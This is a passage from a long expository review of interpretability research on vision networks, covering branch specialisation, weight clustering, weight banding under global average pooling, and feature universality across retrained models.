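*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful explanation. It reports that the features that reappear across runs account for most of a dictionary's ability to reconstruct a model's activity and preserve its predictions, while the unstable ones have little effect individually. But the unstable features aren't simply noise. Two runs may find the same plane in a layer's activity but describe it with different pairs of directions, much as two maps of one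 city can use differently rotated grids. If the same is true of vision models, a circuit's most important nodes may well reappear when the dictionary is retrained. For the others, it might be better to draw edges between planes than between single features. Retraining the dictionaries behind the freight-car or Granny Smith circuits and comparing the results would test this directly.

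## Specialised groups of features within a network

Most circuits that people have analysed by hand contain no more than a few dozen features. Networks may also be organised on a larger scale, with features of one kind grouped together and connected mainly to each other. Much of the evidence for this comes from networks whose designers divided some layers into branches.

### Branches in AlexNet and InceptionV1

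A branch is a sequence of layers that runs alongside others and receives nothing from them until their outputs are combined. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches so that they could train the network on two graphics processors. They did not assign the branches different tasks, but after training, one branch had black-and-white Gabor filters in its first layer, and the other had detectors for colour that changes slowly across the image. *Branch Specialization* names this tendency and treats it as a structural phenomenon, alongside equivariance and weight banding.

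The clearest later examples come from the 5×5 branches of InceptionV1. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons but contains all nine that respond to black and white next to colour. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch has 96 of the 480 neurons and contains all 30 curve-related ones, including detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes. It also has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which use the same simpler features as the curve detectors.

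To see how unlikely this is, suppose that training assigned features to neurons at random. The first of the nine detectors in mixed3a would have a 32 in 256 chance of landing in the 5×5 branch. If it did, the next would have a 31 in 255 chance, and so on:

(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 0.0000000025

That is about 2.5 in a billion. For the 30 curve features, the same calculation gives less than one in 10²⁰.

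These figures would be correct if someone had named the category before looking at the layer. The researchers instead looked through the branches and reported the patterns they noticed. If any of 1,000 categories of nine neurons would have caught their attention, the chance of finding at least one entirely in this branch could be as high as 1,000 × 2.5 in a billion, which is still only 2.5 in a million. It is harder to correct for possible bias in the categories, since people decided which neurons counted as "curve-related" and may have been more willing to include a doubtful neuron if it was in this branch.

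The calculation also treats the nine detectors as independent. If similar features tend to form together for any reason, a cluster is far more likely than calculated. The calculation therefore rules out random scattering, but not any particular cause of the clustering.

### Filter size and the effect of branching

One possible cause is filter size. Although the 5×5 branches are small, they have the largest filters in their layers, and a large filter may be better for detecting an arc. *Branch Specialization* notes, however, that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers with fairly similar features at the same scale. If only filter size mattered, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should contain curves and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b should contain colour, but neither does. So filter size can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it.

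The article suggests that specialisation comes from a feedback loop during training, though it offers this as an intuition and doesn't test it. Suppose the bottleneck in one 5×5 branch happens to carry slightly more information about short curves. Neurons after it can then learn to detect long curves more easily than neurons in other branches. Once they do, training adjusts the bottleneck to pass on even more information about short curves, so a small initial difference grows into a clear division between branches.

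Experiments with toy networks support parts of the idea. Li and Deza (2021), in *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, trained small two-branch networks on striped patterns called Gabor patches. One network was trained to report the angle of the stripes and the average colour. It had a convolutional branch, which suits the angle task, and a fully connected branch, which suits averaging. In all ten training runs, the convolutional branch specialised in angle and the fully connected branch specialised in colour.

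They then used two identical convolutional branches and asked for the angle and size of the stripes. In some runs, they trained on both tasks at once, and in others they switched between tasks after a set number of epochs, or passes through the training data. The table gives the average error on the angle task when they switched off one or both branches after training:

| Network | Both branches on | Better branch only | Other branch only | Both off |
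|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different branches, both tasks at once | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Identical branches, both tasks at once | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.272 | 0.338 |
| Identical branches, switching every epoch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Identical branches, switching every 10 epochs | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.340 |

Identical branches also specialize, so specialization doesn't require different filter sizes. Switching tasks every ten epochs led the branches to share the work, but those networks also learned the angle task much less well, so the sharing may partly reflect poor training.

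Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, offer a mathematical reason why identical branches come to differ. They study networks whose output f is the sum of the outputs v₁, v₂ and so on of separate branches. If L is the error, the gradient for a weight w in branch k is

∂L/∂w = (∂v_k/∂w) × (∂L/∂f)

The second factor is the same for every branch, because it depends only on the error of the whole network. The first is specific to branch k and is small if the branch hardly responds to the picture. Suppose the output is too low for some picture, and a change to a weight in branch 1 affects that branch ten times as much as the same change to the matching weight affects branch 2. Training then changes branch 1's weight ten times as much. Once branch 1 has corrected the output, the shared factor is zero, and that picture no longer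 changes branch 2's weights.

In a classifier with 16 identical branches trained on CIFAR-10, some branches became important for particular classes, while others contributed almost nothing. Branches also specialised within classes. One was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses and deer, and another about pictures of the whole animal. This result only partly supports the account of curves and colours in InceptionV1's early layers, because the classifier's branches met only at the final output, whereas InceptionV1 combines its branches after every block.

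### The same division without branches

The split between colour and black and white in AlexNet recurs when researchers retrain the network. According to *Branch Specialization*, it also appears in other designs whose first few layers have two branches, and in networks trained on the Places scene photographs instead of ImageNet. The article doesn't report how many networks the researchers trained, and describes the recurrence of curve branches as anecdotal.

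Training keeps making the same division, perhaps because ordinary layers already contain two groups of neurons, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between them. If a designer cuts such a layer in two, the network loses least when the cut falls between the groups.

The researchers tested this on the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They took the absolute value of every weight between the layers, so that strong excitation and strong inhibition both counted as strong connections. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns:

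|W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u gives one number to every neuron in the first layer, and each v gives one to every neuron in the second. The σ values are the strengths of the patterns, starting with the largest. An invented example has one colour neuron and one black-and-white neuron in each layer:

| Absolute weight | To colour neuron | To black-and-white neuron |
|---|---|---|
| From colour neuron | 4 | 1 |
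| From black-and-white neuron | 1 | 2 |

Here σ₁ is about 4.4, and u₁ and v₁ are both (0.92, 0.38). The colour neurons get 0.92 and the black-and-white neurons get 0.38, so the main pattern separates the two kinds.

In InceptionV1, the strongest pattern also separated colour from black and white. The second strongest seemed to separate features by frequency, meaning how fine their detail is. The researchers found the same two axes in an InceptionV1 trained on Places365. They then predicted that a network with more than two branches would divide its features by frequency as well as colour, and trained a small ImageNet network with four branches in its first layer. The branches specialised in high-frequency black and white, medium-frequency mostly black and white, medium-frequency colour, and low-frequency colour.

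The successful prediction makes it more plausible that branches reveal an organization that exists even without them. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah calls the result for unbranched layers more satisfying because it arranges neurons along several axes instead of dividing them into two groups.

Still, two early layers are weak evidence for a claim about whole networks. Brightness and colour are among the simplest properties of a picture, and a network can detect many edges without using colour. Separating the two doesn't imply that later layers separate, for example, animals from buildings. Both unbranched networks also had the same design, and the researchers trained only one four-branch network.

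The decomposition can also make neurons look grouped when they aren't. Suppose the four weights in the table were 16, 4, 4 and 1. The numbers in u₁ and v₁ would be 0.97 for colour and 0.24 for black and white, which looks like an even sharper separation. But both first-layer neurons would send 80 percent of their total weight to the colour neuron and 20 percent to the other, so the apparent separation would only reflect the colour neurons' larger weights overall. Comparing the result with shuffled weights, or correcting for each neuron's total weight, would help rule this out, but *Branch Specialization* doesn't report doing either.

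### Later layers

Branch specialization is harder to find deeper in a network. AlexNet's later layers also have branches, but their features seem to form dozens of small clusters, each in one branch, instead of one overall division. The researchers found it hard to be sure they weren't seeing patterns in noise. In InceptionV1, the 5×5 branch of mixed4a seems to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but they hadn't classified enough of the layer's features to support this with a count.

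Residual networks such as ResNet-50 may contain a less obvious kind of branch. Each block adds its output to a running total, so one can picture the blocks as parallel branches instead of a sequence. *Branch Specialization* reports, again without counts, that blocks in very deep networks such as ResNet-152 often specialize, perhaps because their exact order matters less there.

Olah suspects that superposition hides the organization of later layers, because superposition works best when unrelated features share neurons. A neuron that detects both cars and dogs, for example, belongs partly to two groups, and so do its weights. If he is right, sparse autoencoders should make the groups easier to see.

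In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) tried this on layers mixed4a to mixed4e. Each sparse autoencoder covered a whole layer, so its features could draw on neurons in all four branches, and Bozoukov measured how much of a feature's direction lay in each branch. The examples suggest that the 5×5 branch of mixed4a does favour complex shapes. In mixed4b and mixed4c, the 5×5 branches favour animals in particular poses or positions, and in mixed4d and mixed4e they favour body parts and particular species. Colour features in mixed4d lie largely in the 1×1 branch.

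Bozoukov also traced a circuit from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through animal faces in mixed4c, to white fluffy dogs and dog legs in mixed4d. At every step, the 5×5 branch contributed more to the features than any other branch, although nothing in the design specifically links the 5×5 branches of successive layers. Each branch receives the outputs of all four branches in the layer before it. A chain of such circuits would be a structure that spans several layers, but this is a single example.

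The measurements are also hard to interpret without a chance level, which Bozoukov doesn't give. The 5×5 branch accounts for about 40 percent of the norm, or length, of the mixed4c feature in the circuit. It has only 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, so this seems like a lot. But a direction spread evenly over all 512 neurons would already have

√(64/512) ≈ 0.35

of its length in the branch. Measured by squared length, the share would be 12.5 percent. If the 40 percent refers to ordinary length, it is barely above chance.

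The choice of training data is another reason for caution. Bozoukov used the ten positions in each photograph where the layer was most active, which leaves out most backgrounds. ImageNet also contains many animals, so animal features might be common in every branch. Showing that the 5×5 branch specializes in them would require counting every feature in all four branches, like the count for curves in mixed3b.

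### Clusters in the weights

Other researchers have looked for groups without using branches or deciding beforehand what the features mean. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats each network as a graph with neurons as nodes. The strength of an edge is the absolute weight between two neurons or, in a convolutional network, the sum of the absolute weights in the grid that joins them. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the neurons into 12 groups, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups.

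To measure how good a division is, they used the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X_i. The volume, vol(X_i), is the sum of the edge strengths of every neuron in the group. If a group's internal edges have a total strength of 4 and its outgoing edges a total of 2, its volume is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, because each internal edge counts once for each of the two neurons it connects. The group contributes 2/10 = 0.2 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it.

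Any layer with a few large weights and many small ones can look somewhat clustered, even if the large weights are in random places. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks in the same way. For networks trained on ImageNet, the n-cuts give the following average shares leading outside a group:

| Network | Trained weights | Shuffled weights |
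|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Each trained network was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, so the effect is probably real, but it is small, between about 0.3 and 5 percentage points. The groups in Inception-V3, a successor to InceptionV1, are by far the most separate, but its shuffled copies are nearly as clustered. Almost all of the separation therefore comes from the branches its designers built in, not from what it learned.

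Smaller networks gave mixed results. Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were usually no more clustered than their shuffled copies. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 without special measures were much less clustered than their shuffled copies, with 68 percent of a group's connection strength leading outside it, compared with 32 percent after shuffling. When the researchers trained the networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, and then removed small weights, the result reversed, to 53 percent compared with 66 percent after shuffling. An earlier report, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found that only one of ten CIFAR-10 networks was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five were less clustered than all of theirs. It described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

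Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters form because parts of a network do separate jobs. They trained fully connected networks on pictures of two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half of the picture separately before combining the results. After pruning, the networks that added were clearly more clustered than their shuffled copies (70.5 percent against 76.5), while those that named the digit were only slightly more clustered (74.4 against 75.3).

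That fits the idea that clusters form because parts of a network do separate jobs, but two other experiments complicate it. If separate jobs produced the clusters, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of lines should have been more clustered than networks trained on either kind alone. Instead, they were more clustered than networks trained only on digits, but less clustered than those trained only on lines. Networks trained on random pixels with random labels also developed clusters if they managed to memorize the labels. They were about as clustered as networks trained on real pictures, although there were no visual concepts to separate. A cluster in the weights therefore need not correspond to a concept like "colour" or "animals".

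### Whether clusters match functions

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing each cluster within a layer with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They switched off each group and measured how much accuracy fell. They also optimized an image to excite all the neurons in a group at once, since neurons that detect related things should be easier to excite together.

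In VGG-16, switching off a typical weight cluster reduced accuracy roughly one and a half times as much as switching off a random group. A single image could also excite a cluster about 9 percent more strongly than a random group. But the accuracy loss was spread more evenly over the 1,000 classes than it was for random groups, so the clusters didn't specialize in particular classes. In ResNet-18, an unusually large number of clusters were important, but the typical cluster was slightly less important than a random group.

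These results show a modest connection between weight clusters and function. Neurons with strong connections to the same inputs will tend to respond to similar pictures, so it is unsurprising that they are slightly easier to excite together. The tests also can't show what a cluster does. Hod and colleagues recommend the method for finding groups that deserve closer study, which seems a reasonable use for it.

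Grouping neurons may be the wrong approach if two computations use the same neurons but different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, compare neurons to wires that several computations can share. They keep a trained network's weights fixed, give each weight a switch, and train the switches to turn off as many weights as possible while the network still performs a chosen task.

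For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers first found the weights needed for all ten classes, then those needed when one class was missing. Removing the weights that only the missing class needed greatly reduced accuracy for that class and hardly affected the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the networks tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. The researchers kept the output layer's connections for the missing class, so the drop in accuracy came from changes to the layers that detect features.

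This is better evidence of specialized parts than the clustering results, because each set of weights has a known effect. However, it doesn't show that the weights form a connected unit or that they detect one kind of feature. Separate parts may even do the same job. In another experiment, they trained a network to add two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. After they removed the weights it used for the first pair, accuracy fell to 20 percent on that pair but stayed at 94 percent on the other. The network had learned addition twice, with its parts divided by the inputs and outputs they used rather than by the operation they performed.

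Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built separate groups of neurons into a network and tested whether the groups took on separate functions. Their toy network had two groups of 100 neurons, each of which saw a different handwritten digit. The network had to report the first digit if both were odd or both even, and the second digit otherwise. The groups only needed to exchange whether their digits were odd or even, so each could specialize in its own digit.

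The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that actually existed. They measured structural separation by Q, which compares the connections within groups with the number expected if connections were random. For this network,

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

so Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 when the groups have no connections between them. On two of three measures of specialization, the groups began to specialize only when Q exceeded 0.49, which means that p was below 0.01. On the third, specialization didn't rise substantially until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, which corresponds to about 18 percent of the possible connections between groups, there was little or no specialization.

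When p is 0.01, only about 1 percent of a group's connections lead outside it, whereas the clusters in the ImageNet networks send between 24 and 66 percent of their connection strength outside. The comparison is rough, because Q ignores connection strength and the toy network is recurrent, but on this evidence such weakly separated clusters are unlikely to work independently. A 2024 revision of the paper, *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, adds that the groups specialise only when features of the environment are meaningfully separable. Colour and brightness may meet this condition better than most of what later layers detect.

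There may also be functional groups that no division of the neurons can reveal. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate representations of content and style in a layer near the end of several vision models. They used pictures of many scenes, each in many artistic styles, and trained a program to divide the layer into a content part, a style part and a remainder. They then compared each picture's nearest neighbours in the two parts. A style ratio of 5 means that neighbours in the style part share the picture's style five times as often as neighbours in the content part do, and the content ratio works the same way. The results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer, depended heavily on how the program could divide the layer:

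| Division of the layer | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| By neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| By directions at right angles to each other | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| By directions at any angle | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Choosing directions separated content from style well, but choosing neurons barely did. This held for most of the models, although style was hard to separate in ResNets. Clustering neurons could therefore find no groups even when a layer has them.

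The researchers chose content and style in advance and trained the program to separate them, so the experiment doesn't show that these are the layer's natural divisions. With recurrent networks trained on simple cognitive tasks, they removed one part to see whether the network lost one ability and kept the other, but they didn't do this with the vision models. Because they studied the activity of one layer at a time, they couldn't tell whether content features in one layer connect mainly to content features in the next.

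## Horizontal bands in the last convolutional layer

Most of the evidence about groups of features comes from examining networks after training. The circuits researchers studied weight banding, a pattern across a whole layer, mainly by changing one thing about a network and retraining it. Ludwig Schubert found the pattern by accident and thought it was a bug. Michael Petrov then ran the experiments that *Weight Banding* describes.

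Matrix factorization can turn each neuron's weights into a small colour image. In most layers these images vary from neuron to neuron, but in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19, nearly all of them consist of horizontal stripes. No single weight is unusual, but the uniformity is striking, and the researchers compare it to the way muscle stands out from other tissue under a microscope. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has no stripes.

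### What a stripe means for a filter

A filter is striped when its weights differ from row to row but hardly at all within a row. If the stripes were perfect, the weight from channel i to neuron j would depend only on the vertical offset v, and we could write it as c_ij(v). The neuron's sum at column m and row n would then be

z_j(m, n) = b_j + Σ_i Σ_v c_ij(v) · Σ_h x_i(m + h, n + v)

The last sum adds up everything in one row under the filter, so moving a feature sideways within the filter's width doesn't change the result. Moving it up or down gives it a different weight. A 5×5 grid would have five different weights instead of 25. Real stripes are less regular, and some have extra weight in the middle of the central band.

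The rows are offsets from the filter's centre, so a striped filter responds to relative vertical position. It can detect sky above grass, but its weights don't specify whether the two are near the top or bottom of the picture.

### How a global average discards position

The averaging step at the end of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 is called global average pooling. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed it as a substitute for fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every position in every channel. Averaging needs no weights, so it can't overfit, and it makes the classifier less sensitive to where an object is. However, a wheel detector contributes the same average whether the wheels are at the top or bottom of the picture.

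The researchers' hypothesis is that bands are a learned way to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise discard. A small invented example shows how this could work. Take a single column of five positions, and a neuron that adds 1 for sky in the row above, adds 1 for grass in the row below, and has a bias of −1. The table gives its value before and after the ReLU for two pictures:

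| Row | Sky in row 2, grass in row 4 | Grass in row 2, sky in row 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 2 | −1 → 0 | −1 → 0 |
| 3 | 1 → 1 | −1 → 0 |
| 4 | −1 → 0 | −1 → 0 |
| 5 | −1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Average | −0.6 → 0.2 | −0.6 → 0 |

Both pictures contain the same amounts of sky and grass, so averaging the sky and grass channels directly would give the same result for both. The neuron responds to how the sky and grass are arranged, so its average activation differs between the pictures. The averages differ only because of the ReLU; before it, they are equal.

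AlexNet doesn't need such a trick because it has no global average pooling. Its first fully connected layer can treat each position differently, and that layer's weights do vary strongly with vertical position.

### Retraining a simplified network

AlexNet differs from the other three networks in many ways, so comparing finished networks can't show that pooling causes the bands. Petrov therefore built a simpler network as a baseline. It has six groups of convolutions with pooling steps between them, a global average that leaves 512 values, and one fully connected layer with 1,001 outputs. After 90 passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, it reliably had bands in its last convolutional layer, and usually in the two layers before it.

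The researchers first trained this network on images rotated by 90 degrees, and the bands became vertical. A bug that treated rows and columns differently would have left them horizontal. The result shows that the direction of the bands comes from the photographs, but not which of their properties matters. An obvious candidate is that most photographs are upright, with ground below and sky above.

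They then changed how the network ends. In the following table, the numbers of weights leave out biases:

| Before the fully connected layer | Values passed on | Weights in that layer | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 49 positions | 512 | 0.5 million | In the last convolutional layer |
| Average along each row | 3,584 | 3.6 million | Apparently gone from the last layer, clear in the one before |
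| No pooling | 25,088 | 25.1 million | None |

Without pooling, the bands disappeared. The researchers call this "pretty strong evidence" that aggressive pooling causes them. It is good evidence, but besides restoring information about position, the change gave the fully connected layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfit its training images. Either of these might have affected the filters.

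Averaging along rows is a more precise test, because it keeps each feature's vertical position and discards only its horizontal position. If bands exist to carry vertical position past the final average, the network should no longer need them. The last layer, 5b, fits this prediction, but layer 5a had clear bands like those in the baseline's 5b, which surprised the researchers. The bands may not have moved from 5b to 5a, since the baseline usually has bands in earlier layers too. Knowing each feature's row may not fully replace detecting that one feature is above another, so the network may still do some of that detection in 5a. The bands in 5a show that the final average can't be the only cause of banding.

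The researchers tried several other modifications to the network, and the bands persisted in all of them. The two changes that did remove bands from the last layer are more informative as a result, since not every change to the design removes them.

### The same changes in three standard networks

A small network built for an experiment might behave unusually, so the researchers trained InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19 from scratch, with the two changes that had clear effects:

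| Network | Ordinary training | Images rotated by 90 degrees | Final pooling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | No bands |
| ResNet-50 | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | No bands |
| VGG19 | Horizontal bands | Vertical bands | Horizontal bands |

Rotating the photographs had the expected effect in every network, so their role is among the study's best-supported findings. Removing the pooling had the expected effect in two of the three networks, but the weights in VGG19 looked much the same as before.

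*Weight Banding* doesn't explain why VGG19 is an exception, but the network's design may. The standard VGG19 has no global average. Its last pooling step keeps the largest value in each 2×2 neighbourhood, and its fully connected layers still receive a 7×7 grid. If the researchers used this version, removing that step restored little information about position, so the bands would be expected to stay. But then the bands had formed even though the classifier already received information about vertical position. If the researchers instead used a version with a global average, the bands survived its removal. In either case, global averaging isn't necessary for bands in VGG19, even if it causes them in other networks.

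The researchers seem to have judged mostly by eye whether a layer had bands, although they also sorted the filters into clusters to compare the types of banding across experiments. A numerical measure would have helped with results like the one for averaging along rows. One simple option is the share of a filter's variation that lies between rows rather than within them, which equals 1 for perfect stripes and averages about 0.17 for random weights in a 5×5 grid.

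The article also doesn't report repeating each experiment with different random starting weights. This is probably not a serious problem. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, retrained small networks on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights and found that most ended up with very similar distributions of filter shapes.

### Whether the bands preserve position

Retraining can show what makes bands form, which nobody could learn by looking at one finished network, but it can't show what the bands do. The hypothesis is about their function, so the evidence for it is indirect. Bands encode vertical position, and in most networks they depend on a step that discards position.

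Other explanations fit the same facts. With a global average, the error signal that reaches neuron j during training is the same at every position p:

∂L/∂y_j(p) = (1/49) × ∂L/∂ȳ_j

Here L is the error, y_j(p) is the neuron's output at p and ȳ_j is its average. Without the average, every position has its own weights in the classifier and therefore its own error signal. A uniform signal might favour filters that are smooth horizontally, because photographs vary less from side to side than from top to bottom. Bands would then be a by-product of training, even if the network made little use of the position they encode. The retraining experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

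Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found independent evidence that position can survive a global average. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, they placed a small CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell using only its averaged channels. It was right 100 percent of the time, even with 49 cells. When they shuffled the order of the averaged channels, accuracy on 49 cells fell to about 21 percent, so the network had evidently used different channels for different places. They could also recover the cell from a ResNet-18 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, without changing its weights.

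This makes the hypothesis more plausible, because it shows that an ordinary classifier passes some information about position through its final average. But Islam and colleagues studied absolute position, whereas the bands encode relative position. Their networks also preserved both the row and the column, and horizontal bands don't encode the column. So position information must pass through the average in at least one other way, and the bands may account for only part of that information.

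Islam and colleagues also tested whether a network uses its information about position. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, they ranked 2,048 channels by how much each one changed when they flipped the picture. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the network's score from 74.0 to 64.7 percent, while setting 500 random channels to zero lowered it to 70.5 percent. *Weight Banding* doesn't report a similar test for bands, which could be done by replacing every weight in a trained filter with the average of its column. This would remove the stripes but keep the total weight from each channel. If accuracy fell much further than after an equally large random change, the network would need the vertical information.

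### Later work on patterns across a layer

Little follow-up work exists, and no later study appears to have retested the bands. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes that very few people worked on circuits in image models. He suggests further research on equivariance and curve detectors but doesn't mention weight banding.

The closest later study is by Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*. They averaged all the filters in a layer into one grid, K, and measured how little it changes when someone rotates or reflects it:

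S(K) = 1 − (1/14) Σ_T ‖T(K̂) − K̂‖

K̂ is the average filter scaled to length 1, and T runs over the seven non-identity rotations and reflections that map a square onto itself. A perfectly symmetric grid scores 1. In networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, most layers after the first scored high, and in VGG networks the score tended to rise with depth.

A layer full of horizontal bands can still have a symmetric average, because bands in different filters can cancel out. If one filter has rows of +1, 0 and −1 and another has the same rows in reverse, their average is zero everywhere. Bands that don't cancel make the average less symmetric, since rotating them turns them vertical. A 3×3 grid with equal weights in its middle row and zeros elsewhere scores only about 0.67 for symmetry. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier one.

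Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that the average filter in ResNet-18 was lopsided in some layers where the filter moves two positions at a time. With images 224 pixels wide, such a filter reaches the border of zeros at the top and left of the grid but never at the bottom and right. Training ResNet-50, which has the same problem, on images 225 pixels wide made its filters more symmetric. So did several other changes that removed the imbalance. As with the rotated images, retraining linked a pattern in the weights to a specific cause outside them.

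They also retrained a network that labels every pixel, changing how it treats the borders, and compared its labels for a picture and a shifted copy. The share of matching pixels rose from 95.4 to 98.1 percent, while accuracy hardly changed. The gain may come directly from the better treatment of the borders rather than from the symmetry of the filters, but the pattern did lead the researchers to the problem with the borders.

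Weight banding has not led to anything comparable. Petrov and his co-authors could not tell whether bands are good or bad for a network. Bands encode useful information, but if the network could pass position to the classifier more efficiently, the channels might be free to represent other relationships between features. They made no recommendation to designers and ended with a list of experiments they had discussed but not run.

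Researchers hoped that structures like this would help them build a higher-level account of a network from its circuits. So far, the bands describe how a layer's connections are arranged, but not what they compute. Nobody has identified which features the bands combine, or which classes depend on them. Someone could start with a single banded neuron, label its strongest inputs row by row, and check whether their arrangement matches the layout of the objects the neuron helps to recognise, as it does in the car circuit, where windows are above wheels.

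## Comparing circuits across networks and with animal vision

Horizontal bands form in InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet. Features and circuits might also form in some networks and not in others. Olah and colleagues claimed in 2020 that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. If the strongest form of this claim is true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it with every new network, but if the claim is mostly false, they would have to start again with each network.

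### What it means for two networks to match

The weakest version of universality holds that two networks have neurons that tend to respond to the same pictures. A stronger version holds that these neurons detect the same feature. The strongest holds that both networks also build the feature through the same connections.

Correlated activity doesn't establish that two neurons detect the same feature. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a detector for fur texture and a more sophisticated detector for dog bodies. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another 20 show other furry things. A fur detector in one network fires at all 120 pictures, and a dog-body detector in another fires at the 100 dogs. If each neuron outputs 1 or 0, their correlation is 0.90. To tell the detectors apart, someone would have to test them on pictures that show fur without a dog, such as a fur rug,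 or a dog without fur.

Finding the same feature in two networks doesn't show that the same connections produce it. Different connections can produce the same responses, as with the orientation of high-low frequency detectors. Olah and colleagues thought that if networks have analogous features in several layers, it would be natural for those features to connect in the same ways. This is plausible, but when features are correlated, a network may be able to use one in place of another. For example, a dog-head detector could draw on fur in one network and on dog bodies in another.

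They also said that a proper demonstration would require characterising several features, showing that those features (and not just correlated ones) form in many models, and then finding the same weight structure between them over several layers.

### The evidence in 2020

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a couple of low-level features form in InceptionV3, in networks trained on the Places365 scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet. They found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully.

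They called this evidence anecdotal, which seems right, since they did not report how many networks they examined or which features they looked for and failed to find. They suspected that universality was true, but did not know whether low-level features were typical in this respect.

The best early evidence about connections comes from high-low frequency detectors, because the circuits researchers found similar groups of fine-texture and coarse-texture inputs to these detectors in other networks. They compared weights as well as responses, but for only one family of features.

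### Matching neurons between retrained networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues had already compared networks more systematically. They trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random starting weights. They removed AlexNet's branches so that any grouping of neurons would come from training. The four networks classified between 58.6 and 58.9 percent of test pictures correctly.

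For each neuron in one network, they looked for the most similar neuron in the same layer of another. If x and y are the activities of two neurons, the correlation is

r = E[(x − μ_x)(y − μ_y)] / (σ_x σ_y)

where E is the average over photographs and positions, μ is a neuron's mean activity and σ is its standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the two activities rise and fall together exactly, whatever their scale.

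| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, but from the third layer on, most had no good match. This weakens the case for universality at the level of single neurons, because neurons should be easy to match between networks with the same design and training pictures.

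However, a low correlation doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Suppose a neuron in one network adds a cat feature and a car feature, while a neuron in another adds the same cat feature and a boat feature. If the three features vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the neurons is only 0.5, even though both networks contain the cat feature.

Li and colleagues addressed part of this problem by predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. A good prediction needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons in the two networks span similar spaces but divide them along different axes. Retrained sparse dictionaries may differ in the same way.

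In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. In the third layer, the error was higher without a penalty (0.43) than with a light one (0.38). A mapping without a penalty can use any weights that a penalised one can, so the fitting procedure probably caused some of the failure. The experiment therefore does not show how much the later layers have in common.

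### Shared units in very different models

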